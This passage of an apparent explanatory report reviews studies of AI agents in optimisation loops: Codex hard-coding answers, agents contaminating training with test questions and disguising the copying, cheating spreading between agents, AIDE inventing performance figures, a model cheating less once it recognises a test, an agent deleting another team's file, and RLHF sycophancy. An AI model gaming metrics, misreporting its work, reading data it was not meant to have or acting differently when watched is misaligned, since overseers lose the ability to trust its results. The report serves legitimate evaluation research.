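The first term measures how often the program names the wrong verses, the second is the share of words it assigns to the wrong verse, and the third is the share of non-recitations it fails to reject. The agents started from a program that rejected everything, which scored 1 + 1 + 0 = 2.

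Askarbekuly and colleagues ran Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.5) three times each. Each run could last up to an hour or 30 experiments. The same instructions told both agents to keep a change only if the score improved and to prefer the simpler of two equally good solutions. Neither agent could edit the metric.

Codex finished with an average score of 0.007 and Claude with 0.078, a tenfold difference. Yet all six runs had found the same basic method, which was to standardise the spelling, use short sequences of words to find the likely chapter, and then align the transcript with the text. Claude's runs stopped after 12 or 13 experiments with scores between 0.062 and 0.088. After 13 experiments, Codex's scores were between 0.026 and 0.044, which is better than Claude's but by much less than a factor of ten.

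Codex gained the rest of its lead by adding special cases. Its final programs contained 39, 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude's contained none. One Codex program matched a single garbled transcript to its verse, which would help only if another user produced exactly the same text. The counts may include a few legitimate constants, because the researchers counted every verse number without judging its purpose.

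Two of the Codex runs scored 0.005 and 0.006, better than the score of about 0.008 that a program would have got by returning the labels themselves. The labels for two recordings were inconsistent and these runs resolved the recordings differently, so a lower score at that point no longer meant a better program.

Memorising was easy because there was no held-out data and the error report included the correct verse numbers whenever a program failed on a recording. Claude received the same reports in its runs but did not add special cases, and it described its remaining failures as unwinnable. Codex raised the score in a way that defeated the score's purpose, but the instructions did not forbid this, and nobody had told Codex of any purpose beyond the score.

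### When memorising no longer pays

For a second study, the researchers held out 107 recordings, told both agents about them, removed the correct answers from the error reports and isolated each run from the others. They also wrote down their predictions in advance. The table shows the averages for both studies.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First study: score | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| First study: verse numbers in the code, by run | 0, 0, 0 | 39, 19, 41 |
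| Second study: score on the data the loop used | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Second study: held-out score | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Second study: held-out score without the rejection error | 0.121 | 0.085 |
| Second study: verse numbers in the code, by run | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The memorised answers disappeared. After the first study, the researchers expected Codex's programs to work poorly on new recordings, but Codex's core method transferred better than Claude's. With the rejection error excluded, Codex's three programs scored between 0.079 and 0.088 on held-out data, and Claude's scored between 0.080 and 0.153.

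Most of Codex's late progress still did not carry over to held-out data. One run stopped after eight experiments with a score of 0.045 on the data it could see. The other two ran for 20 and 22 experiments and reached about 0.008. On held-out data, again without the rejection error, the short run scored 0.088 and the long ones 0.087 and 0.079. There is no sign that the extra experiments did harm, so they were wasted effort more than overtuning.

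Codex's worse overall score comes from one mistake. The short run accepted a recording that was not a recitation, and because the held-out data had only two such recordings, this added 0.5 to its score. That is as much as about 26 recitations that a program gets completely wrong, which add only about 0.02 each. An ordinary average has the opposite fault, because a rare case has little effect on it. Giving the rare case its own term in the metric fixes this, but two examples are too few to measure how well a program handles that case.

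The best program replaced one in the app that the developers had built by hand over several months. It scored 0.079 on the held-out data and the old program scored 0.760, but most of that gap also comes from a single error. The old program had accepted one of the two non-recitations, and without that error it would have scored about 0.26, roughly three times the new program's score. The researchers also picked the winner by its held-out score, so some of its lead may be luck.

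The study had only three runs per agent, on one task and with one version of each model. Because the researchers made all four changes at once, the study can't show which one stopped the memorising. They suspect that telling the agents about the held-out data mattered less than making memorised answers useless. Two other agents, Cursor and Antigravity, also wrote no memorised answers into their programs, but they ran only in the redesigned set-up, so their results don't help show which change was responsible.

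### Five rules for running a loop

The agents also reached information that nobody had meant to give them. One Codex run used a shared version-control database to read a solution that a Claude run was still working on. Claude twice saved advice for "future runs" in its long-term memory. No instruction prohibited either action. The researchers discarded the affected runs and repeated them from clean copies. They drew five rules from what had gone wrong.

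| Rule | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| Keep data that the loop never touches, and have people score the final program on it | The first study could not tell a better method from memorised answers |
| Never print correct answers in error reports | Codex copied them into its programs |
| Start each run from a fresh copy, with no logs, test data or work from other runs | A Codex run read another agent's unfinished solution |
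| Check the agent's own memory and settings for information carried between runs | Claude left notes for later runs |
| Report each part of the score, and record predictions in advance | One wrong acceptance decided the comparison, and the researchers' own prediction about transfer was wrong |

The third rule relies on a technical barrier instead of an instruction, which matters because an agent may use a source of information that its operator never thought to forbid.

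A language model that reviews the agents' work can also catch memorised answers, without held-out data. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems where they could easily write the answers into their code or edit the tests. The reviewer was very good at spotting clear cases of cheating, and held-out tests added little. But a reviewer of this kind can't measure how well the program will work on new data, so the first rule is still useful.

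In the recitation study, both agents independently flagged the same label as probably wrong and declined to fit it, and a human reviewer confirmed the error. A tuner would have tried to match that label like any other. But the error was an obvious inconsistency in the number of verses, so the finding doesn't show that agents would notice prejudiced labels.

### Shortcuts hidden in the data

Codex's opportunity came from an oversight in the set-up, but Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts on purpose in *BAITBENCH* to measure how often agents take them. They wrote three artificial prediction tasks in which an agent repeatedly edits a program and checks its score on validation data until time runs out. Each task has a shortcut that raises the validation score but fails on held-out data.

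In the first task, many records come from the same source, such as a user or a device. The value to predict is:

$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

Here $x$ is a list of 50 features, $\beta$ is the weight of each feature and $b_e$ is a fixed amount for source $e$ that the features can't predict. Suppose the task is to predict households' electricity use. The features might describe the weather and the building, while $b_e$ reflects the household's habits. The same households appear in the training and validation data, so a program can get a very low error by averaging each household's past use. But the held-out data contains only new households, so there is no past use to average.

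In the second task, every validation example has near copies in the training data with exactly the same answer, and the held-out examples have none. In the third, the features and labels are random, so there is nothing to learn and an honest evaluation should give about 50% accuracy.

Prasad and colleagues ran each of seven agents on 180 versions of these tasks. Two language models judged every run, and 57.1% of their judgements were that the final program gamed the metric. The rate was 82.5% for the first task, 72.5% for the second and 16.3% for the third. With a third judge, from a model family not used for the agents, the overall rate was 59.5%.

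The low rate for coin flips understates how often agents broke the rules. The instructions let them use the validation labels only through the scoring program, but agents frequently read the labels directly to compare models. The judges counted this as gaming only if the final program depended on it. They also disagreed most about this task: one found gaming in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%.

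Some of the runs in the first task may be less serious than "cheating" suggests. In half of all runs, the instructions asked only for the best score. An electricity company forecasting demand from its existing customers should use each customer's history, so an agent that assumed this kind of purpose would have chosen a sensible method for a different task.

The other half of the runs are stronger evidence because their instructions warned against these shortcuts, including near copies and overlapping sources, yet the rate fell by only 6.2 percentage points.

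| Agent | Judged as gaming, no warning | Judged as gaming, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All | 60.2% | 54.0% |

GPT-5.4 accounts for most of the improvement, and DeepSeek's rate went up. Kimi's rate is low partly because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. In the remaining runs, its rate was 46.8%. In a further test, the researchers asked agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it. This barely changed the rate, which was 56.3% with the step and 55.6% without it.

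Most agents showed signs of recognising the problem. Another language model read the transcripts of runs that both judges had classed as gaming. For six of the seven agents, it found that the agent had named the shortcut or questioned its own method in at least 88% of those runs. Kimi was again the exception, with no such sign in almost half of its runs.

A held-out set drawn at random from the same records would not have exposed the first two shortcuts, because it would have contained the same households and the same near copies. Someone who follows the first of the five rules therefore also has to ask how the program's future data will differ from the current data, and choose held-out data that differs in the same way.

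### Breaking a rule that the agent has stated

An agent might reasonably be unsure whether a pattern in the data is fair to use, but a ban on training with test questions leaves less room for doubt. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one powerful processor to train a small language model for a particular test, such as school mathematics or programming. They could use almost any data or method, but they were not allowed to train on the test questions, change the scoring or submit a different model. A language model checked the agents' work, and any run it caught cheating received the untrained model's score.

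The agents' notes showed that they understood the ban, and most of the time they found other data. Even so, the checker flagged 23 cases of contamination across five agents. Some agents loaded the test questions directly into their training data. Others mixed test questions into examples they described as synthetic, or wrote new examples to match particular questions the model had failed. One agent renamed parts of the copied questions, which made the copying harder to spot.

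Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 23.2%, and the most flags, in 12 of its 84 runs. Rank and colleagues see this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and no flags, so the pattern depends heavily on one agent.

An agent's behaviour on one test is also a poor guide to its behaviour on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a clean record here but gamed the metric in about 62% of BaitBench runs. Kimi K2.5, which had the lowest gaming rate in BaitBench, used the widest variety of forbidden methods in PostTrainBench.

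Some violations look more like mistakes. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on one test's evaluation questions, which are in public files labelled as training data. In another run, the same agent noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with a paid AI service. More than four hours later, after several failed attempts, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the restriction was probably no longer in the limited amount of text the model could process at once. Repeating the rule during a long run might prevent such a lapse, but it would not help with an agent that disguises what it copies.

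Other evidence suggests that instructions can work better than they did in BaitBench. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three versions of the instructions. Without a warning, models cheated in 33.0% of attempts. Under the strictest version, which listed the forbidden behaviour and the penalty of automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%. Warnings may have worked better here because looking up a published solution is easier to recognise as forbidden than a flawed way of modelling data. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest version, and four models cheated more with a warning than without one.

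Cheating also inflated the scores Kouremetis reports. The average pass rate without a warning was 41.5%, but models solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly. Asking the models might not have revealed the difference. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

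Rates can be far lower on other tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks where an agent could skip a check or infer the answer from nearby information. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. AI agents have no single rate of cheating, because each test offers different opportunities to cheat and counts different behaviour as cheating.

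### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how agents behave when they can see what their teammates have tried. The 20,111 agents, based on six leading models, shared a record of their submissions. When the record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated.

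Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection against further cheating. In experiments that changed only whether a teammate's cheat was labelled accepted or rejected, nearly every agent copied the accepted cheat and most copied the rejected one. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated afterwards.

The effect also carried over when Vaid gave agents a different problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

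This is a problem for any loop that keeps a log, because discarded edits stay in it. An agent in Karpathy's loop can see its failed experiments, and teams of agents often share theirs to avoid repeating them. Vaid's results suggest that an operator who catches a cheat should remove it from the log before another agent reads it. The operator should also restart any agent that has already seen it, since cleaning the log alone did not bring the rate of cheating back down.

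### Do the newest models cheat less?

BaitBench and PostTrainBench tested models that have since been replaced. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how leading models behave in safety tests. It measures how often 20 models cheat at ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, and its results for the newest models are much better. The table combines its figures with others reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

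| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The 0.8% can't be compared directly with BaitBench's 57.1%, so it doesn't show that the problem has almost gone. The tasks are different, and Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than metric gaming. In one of its scenarios, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using.

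Comparisons within Gray Swan's test are more informative because the tasks are the same. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. The estimates are imprecise, but the older model's rate is well above the range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Recently released models can still cheat often. Hydrogen, one of Google's Gemini 4 models, dates from November 2026 and cheated in 18.6% of runs. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

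A low rate of gaming may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs in an environment built to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when an added line said that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

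On peralice's own benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two models are tied at 4.1% in Gray Swan's test. Fable 5.2 also exploited the scoring in a task whose flaws were unintentional. The post describes a few days' work and calls its findings very tentative, and the result for the added line comes from a single environment. If that result holds more widely, tests will underestimate how often such a model cheats in ordinary use. The newest models probably cheat less than those in BaitBench, but nobody has shown that the rate in an unattended loop is as low as 1%.

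### What human direction adds

In all these experiments, people decided what the agent should work on and how to score it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examines what happens when an agent has to make more of those decisions itself. The researchers asked an agent to write new benchmarks for AI research agents. Other models then attempted the tasks, and the loop favoured benchmarks on which those models scored badly, because a test that every model passes cannot measure progress.

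An agent could game this metric by writing impossible or broken tasks. Li and colleagues therefore had a language model check whether the tasks were correct, feasible and useful, and the loop built only on versions that passed. They also tried the tasks on models outside the loop, whose results the agent never saw. If a benchmark was hard only for the models inside the loop, the agent had probably exploited weaknesses specific to those models.

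Without human help, the agent produced a benchmark that was close to useless, because models scored between 80 and 98 out of 100 on it. The researchers then tried two levels of direction on a benchmark about whether authors' replies answer their reviewers' criticisms. The table gives the scores on the best version from each run, and lower scores mean a harder benchmark.

| Human direction | Muse Spark 1.1 (in the loop) | Nemotron (outside the loop) | Claude Opus 5 (outside the loop) |
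|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed instructions and chosen sources | 43.5 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

Detailed direction roughly halved the scores of the two weaker models. Nemotron's score fell about as much as Muse Spark's, so the agent had not just found tasks that are hard for one model. Detailed direction helped less on another benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that had already failed. Opus 5 still scored 84.4 on that benchmark with detailed direction.

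The size of the effect is uncertain because the result without human direction comes from a single run. The agent chose its own subject in that run, so the benchmarks differ in more than the amount of human help. Muse Spark also wrote the tasks, attempted them and judged their quality. Li and colleagues expect the need for human direction to change as models improve.

The quality checks also found that one of the agent's benchmarks included the answers in the files it gave to the models. The researchers in the recitation study had made much the same mistake when their error reports printed the correct verses, so having an agent design the metric does not remove this kind of loophole. Operators also cannot yet rely on an agent to find the loopholes that other agents use. Li and colleagues built a second test, HackBench, to measure this ability, and current research agents could not locate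 the cheating well enough.

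## Do AI agents correct for bias in the data when they build models?

General-purpose AI agents often ignore bias in the data unless their instructions name a specific gap to reduce. In a study of skin-cancer detection, even detailed instructions did not make the agents' models fairer. Agents have done much better on simpler data, when the score they were optimising was the gap between groups.

### A dermatologist asks for a model

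Richter and colleagues studied what would happen if a doctor with no technical training asked an agent for a skin-cancer classifier. They tested AIDE, an early leader on OpenAI's MLE-bench, and MLZero, an Amazon agent that builds on the AutoML tool AutoGluon. MLE-bench consists of 75 past Kaggle competitions, 14 of them medical. Its melanoma competition has no data on skin tone, so the score does not measure fairness between light and dark skin.

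Both agents received Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of about 17,000 skin images with a skin-tone label for each patient. Each agent had 20 steps of up to an hour to write and improve a program that separates malignant lesions from benign ones. The researchers tested the finished models on 656 images from a separate collection, Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), in which biopsies had confirmed the diagnoses. *DDI-CoCo* (2024) reports that 208 of these images show light skin, 241 medium skin and 207 dark skin.

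The researchers wrote four versions of the request, each adding to the one before, and ran each agent seven times on each version. They also read the code to see what the agents had done about skin tone.

| What the request said | AIDE's programs | MLZero's programs |
|---|---|---|
| Classify lesions as malignant or benign | Never used the skin-tone column | About half used skin tone as an input; none tried to improve fairness |
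| Also: "Be fair towards skin tone" | Never used the skin-tone column | Used skin tone as an input and reweighted malignant and benign cases, regardless of skin tone |
| Also: keep the AUC gap between light and dark skin minimal without harming overall performance | 3 of 7 measured the gap correctly and tried to reduce it | Much the same, though two also reported the AUC for each group |
| Also: consider filtering, upsampling or reweighting | All 7 measured fairness and tried to improve it, often by reweighting | 2 of 7 reweighted the skin-tone groups |

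The more precise requests changed the code but did not reliably narrow the gap. Every model from either agent had an AUC at least 0.10 below that of a panel of three dermatologists. The study plots its other results without exact values, on axes that run from 0.55 to 0.75 for AUC and from 0.05 to 0.30 for the AUC gap between the best- and worst-served groups. Three programs written by experts beat both agents on both measures, and their results varied much less. AIDE also beat MLZero on both measures, although its language models processed about 6 million tokens (short pieces of text), compared with 86 million for MLZero's.

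One reason may be that these agents usually keep whichever program predicts best on validation data. An instruction about fairness can then change which programs an agent tries, but not which one it keeps.

AIDE's written reports were not a safe substitute for checking the models. Bugs in its software caused some early runs to finish without a working program, yet AIDE still produced reports with invented performance figures. The researchers fixed the bugs before collecting their results, but a doctor who read only the report might not have noticed anything wrong.

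### Why reweighting did not help

Reweighting makes each image from a rare group count for more during training. A common choice of weight for group $g$ is:

$$w_g = \frac{n}{K\,n_g}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of images, $K$ the number of groups and $n_g$ the number of images from group $g$. According to *FEDD* (2023), Fitzpatrick17k has 3.6 times as many images of light skin as of dark skin. With 3,600 images of light skin and 1,000 of dark skin, the weights would be about 0.64 and 2.3, so both groups would have equal influence on the model.

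But the model would still have only 1,000 images of dark skin to learn from, and errors in their labels would also count for more. *FEDD* reports that over 30% of the disease labels in Fitzpatrick17k are wrong, though a wrong disease name does not always turn a malignant label into a benign one. Reweighting had not taught the models to recognise cancer on the darkest skin. In the programs' intermediate results, Richter and colleagues found that the AUC for that skin was often close to 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

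Human experts have also had trouble correcting for bias. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared ordinary training with ten methods that might reduce bias, including one that shows the model rare groups more often. Across ten medical image datasets, none of these methods was significantly better than ordinary training. The agents that followed the fourth request were using standard methods with a weak record.

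Human-built models have also performed close to chance on dark skin. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou et al., 2021) tested three skin-cancer models on 440 images from an early version of the Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) dataset. The AUCs were between 0.61 and 0.72 on light skin and between 0.50 and 0.57 on dark skin. One model detected 69% of cancers on light skin and 23% on dark skin. The researchers retrained that model with three methods meant to make it work equally well across groups, but the gap did not shrink significantly. They had no skin-tone labels for the training images, so they used each image's source as a rough substitute.

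In the final version of that research, *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), further training on better data, the DDI images, closed the performance gap between light and dark skin. An agent can't photograph more patients, but it could warn the doctor that its model barely works on the darkest skin.

Skin tone may not be the only cause of the gap. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) found that skin tone had only a small effect on performance on the DDI dataset. When Daneshjou and colleagues left out uncommon diseases, one of their three models did about as well on dark skin as on light (AUCs of 0.70 and 0.68), but the other two still did worse on dark skin. If a model performs poorly mainly because its training data has too few examples of a disease, giving more weight to a skin tone is the wrong correction.

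### How the experts chose their models

The expert programs trained an ordinary image network with a standard method for 30 passes through the data. They used a rule called minimax Pareto selection to decide when to stop and which saved version to return. Richter and colleagues credit the rule to *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020).

As Zong and colleagues define it, the rule first discards any version that another version can replace with a gain for at least one group and a loss for none. The remaining versions form the Pareto front. From these, the rule picks the version with the best AUC for its worst-served group:

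$$h^* = \underset{h \,\in\, \text{front}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \min_{s}\ \text{AUC}_s(h)$$

Here $h$ is a version of the model and $s$ is a group. The table shows three invented versions. The average, a rough stand-in for the overall AUC, gives light skin 3.6 times the weight of dark skin.

| Version | AUC, light skin | AUC, dark skin | Weighted average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.22 |
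| B | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 |

A loop that optimised only the average score would choose A, and one that minimised only the gap between groups would choose C, even though B scores higher than C for both groups. Minimax selection chooses B because its lower group score is the highest of the three, at 0.70 compared with 0.62 for A.

Version C is an example of levelling down, which means reducing a gap by making the model worse for the group it served best. Zong and colleagues cite earlier research showing that large image models often reach equality this way, and that some methods make the results worse for every group. For diagnosis, they suggest prioritising the worst-served group's result, but they consider equality between groups more important when people compete for something scarce, such as a bed in intensive care.

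Minimax selection picks the saved version of a model that performs best for its worst-served group. In tests of ordinary training, it gave that group a significantly better AUC than selection by overall AUC did, with no significant loss overall. Developers only have to compare the saved versions differently, but the comparison is unreliable if the validation data contains few people from the worst-served group.

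The selection rule may not explain all of the experts' advantage over the agents. All three expert programs used it, but they prepared the data differently. The one Richter and colleagues single out as far fairer than any agent's program also used a cleaned version of Fitzpatrick17k for training, without duplicate or noisy images. Applying minimax selection to the agents' own models would have shown how much the rule adds alone.

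### How much the study can show

Richter and colleagues call their study exploratory. It covers one task, and both agents used OpenAI models from 2025 that newer models have far surpassed. MLZero used GPT-4.1, and AIDE used a mix of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. The researchers plan to test leading models next and to separate the effects of the agent, the language model and the difficulty of the task.

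The test set is also too small to measure gaps precisely. For one of Daneshjou's models, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC on dark skin ran from 0.46 to 0.64. If the AUC for each of three groups is that uncertain, a model that works equally well for all three will still show a gap of about 0.08 on average. Differences of a few hundredths between the four requests could therefore easily be due to chance.

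### When the gap is the score

Stronger agents can reduce a gap between groups when the loop scores them on it. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents, including AIDE and a version of Karpathy's autoresearch, 100 steps to improve each of 18 models. All six used GPT-5.4. In two of the tasks, the metric measured the gap between groups, and the agents also had to maintain accuracy. They could not edit the evaluation code. The table shows the average gap on held-out data over three runs.

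| Task and measure | Starting model | After AIDE | After autoresearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS), average odds difference by race | 0.240 | 0.009 | 0.022 |
| Income (census data), demographic parity difference | 0.173 | 0.011 | 0.003 |

Some other agents were less reliable. On the COMPAS task, the published averages imply that two of the six made no improvement in one of their three runs.

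A very low score on that task doesn't guarantee equal treatment. The average odds difference averages two differences between groups, in the rate of false alarms and in the rate of correct detections. If one group's false alarm rate is 10 points higher and its detection rate is 10 points lower, the two cancel out and the score is zero. The census task has a better safeguard against useless solutions because it required agents to maintain balanced accuracy. This measure averages the accuracy for high earners and low earners, so a model that gives everyone the same answer scores only 50%.

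AIDE nearly eliminated both gaps here, yet it made no clear progress on skin cancer. Zou's version had a newer language model, five times as many steps, simpler data and a metric that measured the gap directly, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the different results.

Agents probably do not correct reliably for bias even when the data is simpler. *LLM-based Code Evaluation for Fairness* tested agents on tasks based on standard datasets, on subjects such as income and credit, and gave them fairness goals. They rarely beat a naive baseline. Accuracy stayed fairly steady from run to run, but disparate impact, the ratio between two groups' selection rates, varied widely. Some agents described a correction in their plans but left it out of the code. Others included one but checked only overall accuracy, so they could not tell whether it had worked.

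### A system built for fairness

A purpose-built system can make these checks compulsory. *FairAgent* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a web tool that uses a language model to guide a user through a fixed series of steps. The tool examines the dataset and suggests which features, such as sex or race, need protection. It then prepares the data, trains an ordinary model and measures the gap. Next it applies an established method for reducing bias and tunes the hyperparameters for the highest accuracy that keeps the gap close to a limit the user has set. The user can overrule its suggestions.

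Dai and colleagues tested the tool on census income data and on records of law students taking the bar exam. They used five language models, two methods of reducing bias and two measures of fairness, with a target gap of 0.05. All 40 results were within 0.01 of the target. Accuracy was usually about 82–85% on the income data and 90% on the law data, though one combination reached only 72.5% on the latter.

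The choice of language model made little difference with one of the two methods, constrained learning, which builds the fairness limit into training. For each dataset and measure, the five models' accuracies were within half a percentage point of each other. This suggests that the results depended mostly on the fixed steps and the established method. A general agent has to decide for itself to look at the skin-tone column, choose a measure, write the correction and check the result, and skipping any of these can leave the bias in place. But Dai and colleagues did not run a general agent on the same tasks, so they can't say how much their workflow adds.

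FairAgent's tasks were also easier to correct. Demographic parity and equalised odds depend on a model's decisions, which a developer can often change by using a different cut-off for each group. If a model's scores for one group are all too low, a lower cut-off for that group will select more of its members. The AUC for a group depends only on how the model ranks the people in it, so moving the cut-off has no effect. In Richter's study, no cut-off could have helped the patients with the darkest skin much, because the models often ranked their cancers barely higher than their harmless lesions.

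## What happens when the metric is human approval?

A chat model trained to win people's approval usually gives better answers at first. But the training also strengthens anything else that people reward, including agreement with their mistakes. And because developers train the model on predicted approval instead of asking people about every answer, too much training can make the answers worse even by those people's standards.

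### How approval becomes a score

Developers start with a language model that can already answer questions. They collect pairs of answers to the same question and ask people to choose the better one. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score $r$, and a standard formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

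If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will choose each half the time. An answer that scores 0.2 higher should win 55% of the time, and one that scores 1.1 higher should win 75% of the time.

Developers can use the score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chat model writes n answers and the user sees the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training makes the chat model more likely to write answers like its high-scoring ones. Either way, the metric is predicted approval. The reward model may mispredict what people would choose, or people may choose the worse answer. Collecting more comparisons helps with mispredictions, but it can't correct people's preference for a worse answer.

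### When predicted approval rises and real approval falls

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the effect of mispredictions in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on 90% of the pairs, then optimised a chat model against a smaller reward model and tracked the scores it received from both that model and the gold model.

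The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed this formula:

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

$d$ measures how far the chosen answers differ from what the chat model would normally write. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. The table uses invented values, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, and assumes for simplicity that the predicted score equals $d$.

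| Answers to choose from | Predicted score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The researchers chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they tested it on up to 60,000. Luck alone can't easily explain the fall in the gold score, because normally distributed noise would exaggerate the improvement without lowering that score.

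More comparisons and larger reward models both led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models predicted choices little better than chance. Some newer methods train the chat model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in these methods too. Correcting for the length of answers did not eliminate it.

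Later work shows how slowly extra data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as:

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

$M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developers allow. Increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million doubles $\log M$, so the KL divergence that developers can usefully allow also doubles, but the best improvement rises by only about 41%. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak score. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well.

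Both studies used a model in place of people. If the gold model had learned from human choices to reward flattery, it would score flattery as quality, and the curve would not show the problem.

### Biases in the comparisons

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features that might win approval without making an answer better: length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement and vagueness. The researchers used a language model to rewrite answers so that one feature was stronger and the rest stayed much the same. For each feature, people compared 100 pairs of answers, with three votes on each pair. The researchers checked whether four reward models made the same choices as the majority.

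The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs, compared with about half for random choices. For jargon and vagueness, the rate was more than half. The models came closest to human preferences on list formatting, which both favoured. The study did not test whether a confident tone wins approval, but it did test jargon, which is similar because it can make an answer sound expert.

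Some of these preferences could have come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer used a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time; when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have exaggerated such patterns, much as image classifiers exaggerate the link between women and cooking. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. People may have judged the features more harshly than usual because the rewriting made them easier to notice.

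Asking several people to judge each pair of answers doesn't necessarily remove a bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, so checking whether they agree will not catch it. A majority vote can even strengthen a shared preference. If each of three raters independently chooses the more agreeable answer 55% of the time, the majority will choose it 57% of the time.

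Using AI judges may not help either. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three general-purpose language models from 2024 and 2025 as judges. The models preferred the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Researchers call a chat model's tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training on human preferences can increase it. They started from a known formula for the result of ideal reinforcement learning:

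$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

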